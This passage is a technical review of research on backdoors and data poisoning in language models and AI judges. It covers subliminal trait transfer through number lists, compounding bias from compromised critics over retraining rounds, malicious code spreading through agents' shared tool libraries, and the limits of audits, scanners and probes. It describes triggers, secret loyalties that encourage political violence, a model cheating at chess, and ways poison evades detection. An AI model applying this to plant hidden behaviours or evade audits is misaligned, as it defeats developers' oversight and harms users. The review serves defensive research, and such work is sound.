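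A backdoor can still pass through text if there is enough of it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students only on lists of numbers from that teacher. Students given 90,000 lists and the teacher's probabilities answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names from the teacher's training data, and never to prompts with men's names or no name. A student given only the numbers needed 4.5 million lists, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. The two results came from different teachers, so the comparison is rough.

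*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) describes the student's task as a noisy inverse problem. The student has to infer how the teacher changed from random samples of the teacher's output, and errors too small to notice in one training step can dominate the final result.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether skills and bad habits transfer. A teacher trained to count letters wrote 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions, and training on these answers raised a student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another test, they altered a teacher so that it cheated in a chess game it could win only by cheating. Students trained on its number lists, again with its probabilities, cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

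The letter-counting skill did not transfer to a model from another family. Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on an ordinary Qwen model's answers. The answers were in ordinary language, as in *Phantom Transfer*, but the results may differ because admiration for a country affects word choice in ways that any model can recognise, whereas skill at counting letters probably doesn't.

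### What the student learns

The 2026 papers on how subliminal learning works agree that number lists can carry a preference without any hidden meaning, and that the effect is strongest when the teacher and student are the same model. They disagree about what changes inside the student and which training methods allow the effect.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activations that pushes its behaviour towards a trait. They found that telling the teacher it loved an animal had roughly the same effect as adding such a vector, and that the student learned a similar one. When they cancelled the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, the student learned almost none of the preference. Their account also predicts which traits do not transfer. For four animals,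 adding the vector did not change the model's stated favourite, and the students did not learn those preferences.

Hadley and Gultepe found support for the idea that the connections between the numbers and the animal are meaningless. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The noise made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. It should have weakened the transfer if the numbers carried real associations with the animal.

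Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about the steering vector. In Hadley and Gultepe's experiments, a student's internal changes resembled the vector only if the researchers had used it to steer the teacher. When the teacher's preference came from a system prompt, the student acquired the preference without that resemblance. Part of the disagreement may come from how the teams defined the vector. Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the system prompt itself, while Hadley and Gultepe measured how the model reacts to a request for information about the animal. This difference would not explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed when they tried to train a steering vector on the prompted teachers' data.

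A single vector also seems too simple to explain the transfer of skills. The best vector that Dubiński and colleagues could train for letter counting reached 48.8%, below the student's 59.8%. It failed completely on counts higher than those in its training data, while the student got 11.1% of them right.

The dispute about training methods may matter more to developers. Many fine-tune models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on this method. Blank and colleagues argued that it needs an adaptive optimiser, which scales the update to each weight separately.

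Feng and colleagues found that both claims depend on how much data the student gets. With 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest LoRA adapter named the cat as its favourite 87% of the time, while a student whose weights were all trained did so only 3% of the time. With 500,000 different lists, full training also transmitted the preference strongly. A non-adaptive optimiser transmitted it too once there were enough different examples. Companies that train on very large amounts of model-written text therefore can't assume that full training protects them.

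In a preliminary experiment without a teacher model, Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on random numbers and changed the models' favourite animal by skipping selected numbers. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs that differed only in random seed or data order. This fits the view that the connections between the numbers and the preference are accidental, and suggests that no general list of suspicious numbers would work as a filter.

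### Mixing in clean data

Clean data can either weaken or strengthen a hidden trait. Clarke and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues nearly eliminated subliminal transfer by taking 25% of the training data from an unbiased teacher. Clarke and colleagues found the opposite when the poisoned prompts contained a trigger. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users by an ordinary copy of the model, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

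The trigger probably explains the difference. Without a trigger, the biased and unbiased teachers answer the same kind of prompt, so the clean lists directly oppose the poisoned ones. When Michael is the trigger, the clean lists instead lead the student to link the German answers to Michael, just as the clean bird names led to the old-fashioned manner being linked to its trigger.

Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model. The share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when the trigger is present is

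L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, for the same task without the trigger. The constants a and c represent the student's resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively. The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated examples leaves it at 0.03.

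The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. Replacing half of them only weakened the effect. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and was zero when all or none were. About 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones were enough to produce the effect.

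Draganov and colleagues' results also fit. Without a trigger, the strength of their attack depended on the share of poisoned text. A set with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so adding clean text would have weakened the attack. Another version, in which mentioning Reagan triggered the liking for Catholicism, worked even though half of the training data was clean.

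This explanation still rests mainly on comparing experiments that used different traits. Clarke and colleagues removed the names in nine settings, and the German answers disappeared in all nine. But without the names, even the undiluted lists had no effect, so these results do not show how clean data would affect an untriggered trait that passes on well by itself.

Clean data is therefore an unreliable defence if the poisoned text has any feature that sets it apart. Text from a critic often has one, such as a fixed template or a limited subject. Clarke and colleagues warn that when a student learns from several specialised models, one model's subject could trigger its hidden trait, and tests on other subjects would miss it. They suggest removing tags and templates that identify the source before mixing the data, but have not tested this.

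### Critiques as training text

How far these findings apply to a critic depends on which of its words the student learns to write. If the critic revises answers itself and the developer trains the student on the revisions, the critic does much the same job as the teacher in Gisler and colleagues' experiment. It usually has more freedom than a teacher that must keep the meaning fixed, and that freedom seems to make a preference easier to pass on. In *Phantom Transfer*, answers to very open-ended prompts made the student name the target more than 50% of the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open-ended ones. So a critic's revisions could plausibly carry a preference at least as well as faithful rewording does.

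In many loops, however, the critic only comments and the policy writes the revision, so the training text is the policy's own writing. The student usually does not learn to imitate a critique that appears only in the prompt, because developers commonly train only on the response, as Gisler and colleagues did. The critic's hidden habits of wording would reach the student only through their effect on the revisions, but its visible suggestions would pass more easily. For example, if the critic keeps recommending a certain software package and the policy complies, the package's name ends up in the training data.

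The evidence applies most directly when a developer trains a new critic on an old one's critiques and scores, since this is ordinary distillation. The new critic learns the old one's visible standards and may also pick up hidden preferences. A backdoor that gives top scores to certain answers resembles the refusal backdoor that Mansurov and colleagues studied, because both produce a short, fixed response to a trigger. If it behaves the same way, training the new critic on the old one's written verdicts would be much safer than training it on the old one's probabilities. But a critic's training data consists of scored answers, some of which may contain the trigger. The new critic would then train on the trigger together with the inflated score, which the students in that experiment never did.

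## What happens to the poison over repeated rounds

When a developer repeatedly retrains a model on its own selected outputs, a small corruption can grow until it dominates, fade away or settle somewhere in between. The result depends mainly on how strongly each round of selection favours the bad answer and how much clean data the developer mixes in.

### A small bias over many rounds

Suppose a model gives one of two answers to a prompt, and gives the bad one 1% of the time. A compromised critic multiplies the odds of the bad answer by 1.1 each round, and the next model reproduces the selected answers exactly. After t rounds,

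odds of the bad answer = (1/99) · 1.1ᵗ

The probability of the bad answer is about 2.6% after ten rounds, 54% after fifty and 99% after a hundred. It never rises by more than 2.4 percentage points in a single round, so a developer who compares each model only with the previous one could easily miss the trend.

The critic needs only a slight bias to make bad answers more common. If it chooses between pairs of answers and picks the bad one in 55% of the pairs that contain one good and one bad answer, it multiplies the odds of a bad answer by about 1.1.

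The KL penalty in RLHF prevents this growth only if the developer always measures the penalty from the same starting model. The same biased critic then raises the probability to just 1.1%, however many times the developer repeats the training. If the developer instead starts each round from the last round's model and measures the penalty from there, the bias compounds.

### How selection changes the next model

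Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, analysed a more general loop. They imagined a company that recruits users to mislead a rival's model. In each round, the model produces K outputs and a user picks one for the next training set. Honest users give output x a value r(x) and pick it with a probability proportional to e^r(x). A share φ of the choices come from malicious users, who have different values r̃(x). If K is very large and the model trains only on the selected outputs, the next model gives x the probability

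p_next(x) = p(x) · [ (1 − φ) · e^r(x) / avg(e^r) + φ · e^r̃(x) / avg(e^r̃) ]

The averages are over the current model's outputs. An output becomes more common if the number in square brackets is above 1. In the two-answer example, every choice is malicious (φ = 1) and e^r̃ is 1.1 times as high for the bad answer as for the other.

A malicious minority can produce the same growth. If 20% of choices come from malicious users, for whom e^r̃ is 1.5 times as high for the bad answer as for the good one, and honest users are indifferent, a rare bad answer grows by a factor of 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1. If e^r is instead twice as high for the good answer among honest users, the bad answer grows only if the minority's e^r̃ is more than 3 times as high for it as for the good one. A planted preference therefore spreads most easily when honest critics have no preference, such as between answers that mention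 two equally good brands.

Wei and Zhang measure how well the model serves honest users by the average of e^r. For very large K, the rule implies that one round changes this average by

(1 − φ) · Var(e^r) / avg(e^r) + φ · Cov(e^r, e^r̃) / avg(e^r̃)

The variance term comes from honest selection and is never negative. If malicious users tend to favour the same outputs as honest ones, the covariance is positive and the average rises despite the attack. If the covariance is negative, the average may fall, depending on which term is larger.

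Wei and Zhang state bounds of a similar form for any K and conclude that the loop is robust whenever the covariance is positive, but this can fail when K is small. Suppose three equally common outputs have e^r values of 10, 1 and 7 and e^r̃ values of 1, 2 and 10, and every choice is malicious. The covariance is positive, but choosing between two outputs at a time (K = 2) lowers the average of e^r from 6 to 5.84. With a very large K, the average would rise to 6.31.

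### Mixing in clean data

If a share α of each round's training data comes from a fixed clean source, the rule becomes

p_next = α · p_clean + (1 − α) · p_selected

where p_selected is the distribution of the outputs that the critic chose. The table applies this to the two-answer example, with a clean source that contains the bad answer 1% of the time.

| Clean share of each round's data | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | In the long run |
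|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 54% | 100% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 14% | 46% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 4.2% | 6.2% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The rows differ little after ten rounds, so a short test would not show whether an α of 5% is enough. If the clean source never contained the bad answer, each round would multiply the share of a rare bad answer by 1.1 × (1 − α). The bad answer would then die out if α were above 9.1%, but with α at 5% its share would settle at 45%.

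These figures assume that each model reproduces its training data exactly, that the critic's bias never changes and that the clean source stays clean. If the critic is a copy of the current model, its bias may grow as the model changes. The figures also assume that clean data makes the bad answer less likely, but clean examples can strengthen a behaviour that depends on a trigger, even within one training run. A hidden preference does not always compound either. Under DPO, a second round of labelled number lists weakened the transfer.

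Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) proved in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that a loop without clean data is unstable, because a small change in the critic's values can completely change where the loop ends up. In the two-answer example, a factor of 1.001 eventually leads to 100% bad answers, just as 1.1 does, whereas a factor of exactly 1 leaves the share of bad answers at 1%.

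They also proved that the loop converges and is stable if the clean share of the data is above (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of outputs the critic chooses among. The clean share must then be more than half for two outputs and more than 87.5% for eight. Few developers could use that much clean data, but the threshold is sufficient, not necessary, and whether the loop always converges below it is an open question. For an infinitely large pool of candidates, Zhao, Fu and Pham proved convergence with much smaller clean shares under some further conditions.

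A stable loop can still settle on the wrong behaviour. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a critic that only accepts or rejects each output. For linear regression, they proved that repeated retraining on the accepted outputs moves the model to the centre of the critic's beliefs. A stricter critic changes how quickly the model gets there, but not where it ends up. Even a biased critic can improve the model at first by removing random errors, but the gains then level off and may reverse, so early improvement is weak evidence that a critic is sound. Yi and colleagues found similar patterns in a small image model and a language model with 135 million parameters.

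### Attacks on image models

Wei and Zhang assume in their equations that each round of training finds the best possible fit. They also tested the loop with real training, using image models and toy data. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten equally common classes. Simulated users preferred the classes in a fixed order, from airplanes (scored 10) and cars (9) down to trucks (1). In each round, a diffusion model (a common type of image generator) produced 50,000 images, and a reward model trained on preference pairs selected 25,000 of them for the next round.

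The attacker flipped the labels on 20% of the pairs, chosen in the main attack to do the most damage while keeping the poisoned reward model similar to the honest one. With honest labels, the generator produced more and more airplanes. Under the attack, it eventually produced mostly the least popular classes, such as horses and ships, and the average score kept falling. The images did not look noticeably worse, so checking their quality would not have revealed the problem.

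Repetition seems to have caused most of the damage. After one round, the average score was 6.36 with honest labels and between 5.47 and 5.65 under five versions of the attack. Images drawn equally from the ten classes would average 5.5, so the first round mostly cancelled the users' preference without reversing it. A developer who tested the model then might have concluded only that training had not worked.

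In the theory, φ is the share of malicious choices, and honest users make the rest. The 20% in this experiment is the share of the reward model's training labels that were flipped. That model then selected all the images, so the poisoned labels corrupted the entire selection. This is closer to a compromised critic than to a few dishonest users, but the attacker also knew the users' preferences and could choose which labels to flip. When a random 20% were flipped instead, the average score fluctuated in one run, rose late in another and gradually fell in a third.

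The main attack also worked on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Wei and Zhang flipped 20% or 50% of the labels in toy data of points in eight clusters.

Wei and Zhang then mixed real images into the CIFAR-10 training data while the attack continued. This moved the generator back towards the real mix of classes, but not towards the classes that users preferred. On the toy data, a large amount of real data had the same effect even with half the labels flipped. They conclude that real data does not defend against the attack. That is fair if the aim is to satisfy users' preferences, since real data contains no information about them, but a return to the real distribution would be a success if the aim is to prevent a planted behaviour.

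Their theorem about real data guarantees a minimum for the honest average. An attack with negative covariance can push this minimum below the level of the real data, but that does not prove the average will fall that far, so the theorem does not settle the question either.

### Copies in shared tools

A harmful pattern can also spread without a critic. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) tested coding agents that write their own tools and save them in a shared library. For each new task, the agent looks up the five most similar tools and uses them as examples for writing a new one. The researchers planted eight malicious tools among 232 ordinary ones. No model's weights change in this setup, but it shows what can happen when someone removes only the original source of a problem.

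The agents never ran the planted tools, but they copied the harmful code into tools of their own. Across six models, this happened in 20.3% to 41.8% of 153 programming tasks. The researchers then deleted the planted tools and ran five more rounds, each time replacing half of the remaining tools in the library with newly written ones. By the fifth of these rounds, agents using Qwen3-Coder-Next were still copying the harmful code into new tools in 68% of tasks, about twice the initial rate. When the planted tools stayed in the library, the figure was 66.7%, so deleting them did not help.

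The outcome varied between models. The infection also persisted with Gemma 4 and Devstral, but it slowly declined with GPT-OSS and disappeared immediately with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax. Wu and colleagues explain this with a formula like those used for epidemics:

new infected tools per infected tool = c · q · s

Here q is how often agents look up an infected tool in a round, c is the chance that an agent copies its code, and s is the share of new tools that survive in the library. The infection can sustain itself if their product is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The bad answer in the earlier example has the same threshold, growing or fading depending on whether 1.1 × (1 − α) is above 1.

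DeepSeek copied the planted code most readily, but its tools were so specific that they were rarely retrieved for later tasks. Qwen wrote general tools that kept being retrieved. The formula still wrongly predicted that the infection would persist with DeepSeek. Wu and colleagues think the prediction failed because the infected tools competed with one another for the same few tasks.

The copies were harder to find than the originals because the agents had renamed them. A blocklist with the names of all the planted tools matched none of 275 infected copies.

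A four-line warning in the agents' instructions worked much better. It told them that code claiming to be mandatory might be malicious, and that they should not copy it unless the task needed it. This reduced the copying rate to at most 1.8% in the main tests and at most 6.7% in any test (one case among 15 tasks), with no significant loss in completed tasks. A general reminder to be careful left the rate at about 30%. The warning prevents new copies but does not delete any already in the library, so the researchers also propose quarantining agent-written tools, which other tasks could not retrieve until a curator had approved them.

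### Restoring a system after removing the critic

Replacing a bad critic prevents further harm, but the model keeps what it learned from that critic. Suppose the developer in the two-answer example discovers the problem after 50 rounds, when the bad answer has a probability of 54%. A neutral critic with no clean data would leave it at 54%. A neutral critic with 10% clean data would take 38 rounds to bring it below 2%. A critic that favoured the good answer as strongly as the old one favoured the bad answer would take 50 rounds to return it to 1%. Restoring a model saved before the attack would return it to 1% immediately.

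*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) provides some experimental support for restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model. The experiments ran four rounds of RLHF on a model with 410 million parameters, using a much larger reward model in place of human judges. Nobody poisoned the data, but reward hacking could still occur. Restarting was robust, while runs from other starting points often failed to recover from early damage. However, restarting also discards useful training.

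Wolf and colleagues got the best results when they trained each new reward model on the preference data from all rounds so far. After an attack, a replacement critic trained this way would learn from the same poisoned pairs, even if it started from clean weights. The developer would have to remove or relabel those pairs before training it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case, with no attacker, in which a habit persisted after its apparent source was gone. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality when users selected it, and one reward signal unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. In an audit, this signal scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of datasets. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions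 of goblins. The habit also spread to responses without that personality. OpenAI explains that later training can reinforce such a habit when developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4. They rose again in GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality but had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI does not separate the effect of these examples from that of the reward signal, so the case does not prove that the old outputs alone caused the rise. The company removed the reward signal, filtered creature words out of the training data and added an instruction against goblins to its coding tool, Codex.

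A developer can filter out examples of a habit that involves a recognisable word. Deleting suspicious examples may not be enough to remove a subtler preference, as with the habits that Gemini 3 Flash inherited. It would be safer to discard everything the compromised critic helped to produce, including selected answers, preference labels, rewritten prompts and any newer critic trained on its verdicts. This requires a record of which version of the critic handled each item.

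The clean-up may also have to include other models. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analysed two models that train partly on each other's outputs. They proved that the pair stabilises if each model receives enough real data. They also found that increasing the share of human-selected outputs for one model can make either model less aligned with its users in the long run. If a developer restores only one of two such models, the other could reintroduce the problem through its outputs.

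Fresh human feedback may not be fully clean data, because the damaged model may have influenced the people who give it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a loop in which users' preferences change along with the model they use. If users have grown used to a habit the attacker planted in the model, their new ratings may partly support it. Ratings collected before the attack would avoid this problem.

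## Finding a compromised critic before it does harm

Developers would rather find a compromised critic before training begins, because cleaning up afterwards can mean discarding everything it helped to produce. An auditor can examine the critic's behaviour, its weights and internal activity, or its training data. In recent experiments, questioning a model almost never exposed a narrow hidden loyalty, scanners found most of the simple triggers, and reading the data worked when the poison was obvious. Nearly all of these experiments used chat models rather than critics.

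### How many random tests it takes

Suppose a judge's trigger appears in one input in 100,000, and an auditor tries 10,000 random inputs. The probability that at least one of them contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The auditor would need to test about 300,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger at least once. Even then, the only sign might be one inflated score, which looks like an ordinary mistake. If the trigger is a secret password, it may never appear in random inputs.

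An auditor has better odds of detecting a poisoned critic in a training loop, because the critic has to encounter its trigger fairly often to change the policy through rewards. If one in 1,000 of the policy's answers contains the trigger, a random sample of 10,000 would include about ten, and the chance of it including none is below 0.01%. So it makes sense to test the critic on answers from the training run instead of a standard benchmark. The auditor still needs trustworthy scores to compare with the critic's.

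### Questioning a model with a secret loyalty

Auditors can also use smarter methods than random search. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how much this helps. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit one politician. The models did this only when the user already showed extreme views that would help that politician.

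The 60,237 synthetic training conversations included many near misses, in which the user was not extreme or supported someone else, and the model refused. In new conversations that met both conditions, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at every model size. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations without an extreme user and at most 1% of those about another politician. A 7B model trained without the near misses was much less selective, showing the loyalty in 22% and 19% of these conversations, respectively.

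The audits were black-box, so the auditor saw only the model's inputs and outputs. Lamerton and Roger used five fixed techniques: asking the model directly about its loyalty, writing the start of its answer, writing the start of a supposedly private scratchpad, prompting it outside the chat format, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique had ten prompts, repeated three times. The table combines the results for the three models.

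| Level | What the auditor knows | Completions that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 |
| 3 | Also what activates the loyalty | 0 of 450 |
| 4 | The politician's name, but not what activates the loyalty | 21 of 450 |
| 5 | Both | Not comparable, because the auditor can ask for the behaviour directly |

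Direct questions worked best at level 4, with success rates of 10% to 17%. Petri, an automated auditing agent, also held 20 conversations with each model at each level. Up to level 4, it gave the loyal and untrained models similar ratings.

Even an auditor with full knowledge could be misled. At level 5, Petri drew out behaviour that looked loyal in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the trained models, but also in 70% of those with the untrained 1.5B model. Comparing results for different politicians was more informative. In Lamerton and Roger's full-knowledge test of the fixed techniques on the 7B model, 18% of attempts succeeded for the right politician, compared with 4% to 8% for each of four others.

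An auditor without a suspect could repeat such comparisons for many names and conditions, but testing 100 possible beneficiaries under 50 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations. A judge should be easier to test, because the auditor can give it the same answer with different company names and compare the scores. However, this test would find only a preference for a name on the list. Kim and Choi's check before training has a similar limit, since the developer has to name the trait.

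The audits also relied on a critic, a language-model judge that first scored the transcripts from the fixed techniques. Only 67% of the transcripts it flagged showed the loyalty, so the researchers checked each flagged transcript by hand. A compromised judge could have hidden the loyalty by flagging nothing.

Training with AI feedback may broaden a model's secret loyalty without making it easier to find. The informal follow-up *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* reports that this training made a narrow loyalty adapt to more conversational contexts, but the model still evaded black-box audits about as well as before.

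Simple triggers sometimes appear in a model's output without any hint from the auditor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a method that feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts. Across six backdoored models, the method found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. It raised a false alarm in only 2 of 1,185 rounds with clean models. The method needs text to feed back, so it would not work on a judge that outputs only a number.

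### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success inspecting the training data than inspecting the models. They trained three more 7B models on mixtures in which 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the conversations were poisoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 then read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rated how concerning they were from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share | How often the loyalty appeared when its conditions were met | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
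|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The monitor's precision fell by more than half as there were fewer poisoned conversations to find, but it may not have become any worse at recognising them. In each sample, it raised two false alarms and gave the top rating to between a third and a half of the expected number of poisoned conversations. These rates are rough because the samples were small.

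A monitor that finds 40% of poisoned conversations and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones would raise mostly false alarms if those rates held when poison was rare. In a million conversations with 0.1% poison, it would raise about 400 correct alarms and 20,000 false ones. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation. This is reasonable when the example openly encourages violence, but an investigator might learn nothing from one reversed preference label.

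Diluting the poisoned data with ordinary conversations did little to weaken the attack, partly because the researchers kept the number of poisoned examples seen in training at about 48,000. The black-box audits were even less effective on the diluted models. At level 4, no technique succeeded more than once in 30 attempts on any of them.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports a similar result for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the number of poisoned examples stayed the same, the amount of clean data had minimal effect on the backdoor. An attacker who can add harmless data may therefore be able to hide the poison without weakening the backdoor much. In some cases dilution strengthened a backdoor, and Clarke and colleagues conclude from these that judging examples one at a time can underestimate what a model will learn from the whole dataset.

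### Tracing a behaviour to its source

A monitor that reads for meaning has little chance against a preference hidden in lists of numbers, and the filters tested against Phantom Transfer mostly failed on ordinary prose too. Data attribution takes a different approach. It estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, whatever the example appears to say. A common estimate is

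influence of example z = g(z)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(target)

Here g(z) is the gradient of the training loss on example z, and g(target) is the gradient for the target behaviour, such as naming the dog as a favourite animal. H⁻¹ corrects for how sensitive the loss is to changes in different weights. Without that correction, the expression is close to the k(c) in the earlier formulas for subliminal learning. The exact H is far too large to compute for a language model, so every practical method approximates it.

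Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (September 2026) tested three such methods in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using number lists that carried a preference for an animal. The student models were Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-3B and Olmo-3-7B, each tested with three animals. The best method, EK-FAC, worked well for Qwen and dogs. Training on the top-ranked 30% of the lists produced as strong a preference as training on the whole dataset, and removing enough of the top-ranked lists pushed the preference below that of the untrained model. EK-FAC helped much less for Qwen and elephants.

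Results varied even more between models. The rankings of whole lists were useful for Qwen, weak for Llama and almost useless for Olmo, except with dogs. Keeping each list but excluding its most influential tokens from training usually worked better. Even so, some tokens with strongly negative scores strengthened the preference when they should have weakened it. The researchers could not explain these differences.

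At the token level, a simpler method mostly did better than data attribution. It identifies the points in each list where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. But a developer would need those other teachers, and would therefore need some idea of what the attacker had planted. Data attribution also needs a target behaviour, so both methods are better suited to tracing a fault that somebody has already noticed than to searching for an unknown one.

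### Scanning the weights

Scanners for open-weight models try to detect a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced one of the best known, the Trigger in the Haystack. Because models memorise some of their training text, the scanner has the model generate text without a prompt and searches the output for possible triggers.

Two papers from November 2026 test other scanners. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the weight changes in a suspect model with those in clean models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a blind scanner that also looks for suspicious actions in the model's output. The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

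| Scanner | Backdoored models found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack, on triggers with a fixed output | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Comparison of weight changes, after a correction | All, in a run with 50 suspect models | 0 of 6 |
| Blind scanner | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 marked "suspicious" |

The low false-alarm rates come from tests on very few clean models. Zero false alarms among 13 models is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. The comparison of weight changes had to be corrected because its original version flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The comparison also separated clean from backdoored models less clearly on Qwen and GPT-2 than on the model used to develop it, and the threshold for Qwen came from a single clean model. The blind scanner caught every backdoor but did not clear any clean model,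 so a developer would have to investigate every model.

Microsoft's scanner worked less well when the backdoor produced varied output. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The largest model it was tested on had 14 billion parameters.

Triggers that depend on meaning may be harder still. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. The cases these scanners handle well are much more like a poisoned judge that gives a 5 in response to a rare word than one whose loyalty depends on context. The scanners also ignore the judge's instructions and rubric.

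### Watching the model's internal activity

Another approach is to use a linear probe to detect when a backdoor switches on. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2024 that probes could detect backdoors in "sleeper agent" models, even though the examples used to build the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The reported AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

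Such a probe can detect a compromised judge only when the trigger is present, so a developer would have to run it while the judge is grading. False alarms could then far outnumber correct ones. Suppose a probe caught 99% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. If the trigger appeared in one input in 100,000, a million gradings would produce about 10 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones.

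It is also unclear how well probes work outside these artificial models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reviews comparisons in which probes did at least as well as monitors that only read text. It also cites one study in which access to a model's internals did not help an auditing agent, and another in which probes failed on a model with a hidden goal.

Internal analysis may be more useful once the trigger is known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into simpler features, on 1B- and 8B-parameter models that switched language after a trigger. The features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the trigger. Some features that detected the trigger did not control the language switch, while removing others suppressed it.

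### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better scanners may not solve the problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that someone who controls a classifier's training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly.

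They proved two results under different assumptions. One concerns an auditor who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The attacker can take any classifier and add a check for a digital signature hidden in the input. The altered classifier's output differs from the original's only if the signature is valid. Nobody without the key can produce a valid signature, so the auditor cannot feasibly find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist and that the auditor's computing time is limited to a polynomial in the size of the problem.

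The other result holds even when the auditor can see all the weights and training data, but it covers only specific, simple kinds of model. For random Fourier features, a method that trains a classifier on randomly generated features of the input, the attacker follows the normal procedure on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. The auditor cannot distinguish the tampered model from a clean one if the continuous learning with errors problem is hard, which follows if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer depends on sparse principal component analysis, a statistical problem, being hard.

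A judge that picks the better of two answers is a classifier, so the signature result applies to it in principle. Goldwasser and colleagues did not show that an attacker could hide a backdoor from someone who inspects the weights of a large language model. They did show how to make a signature-based backdoor that survives further training, so more training may not remove one.

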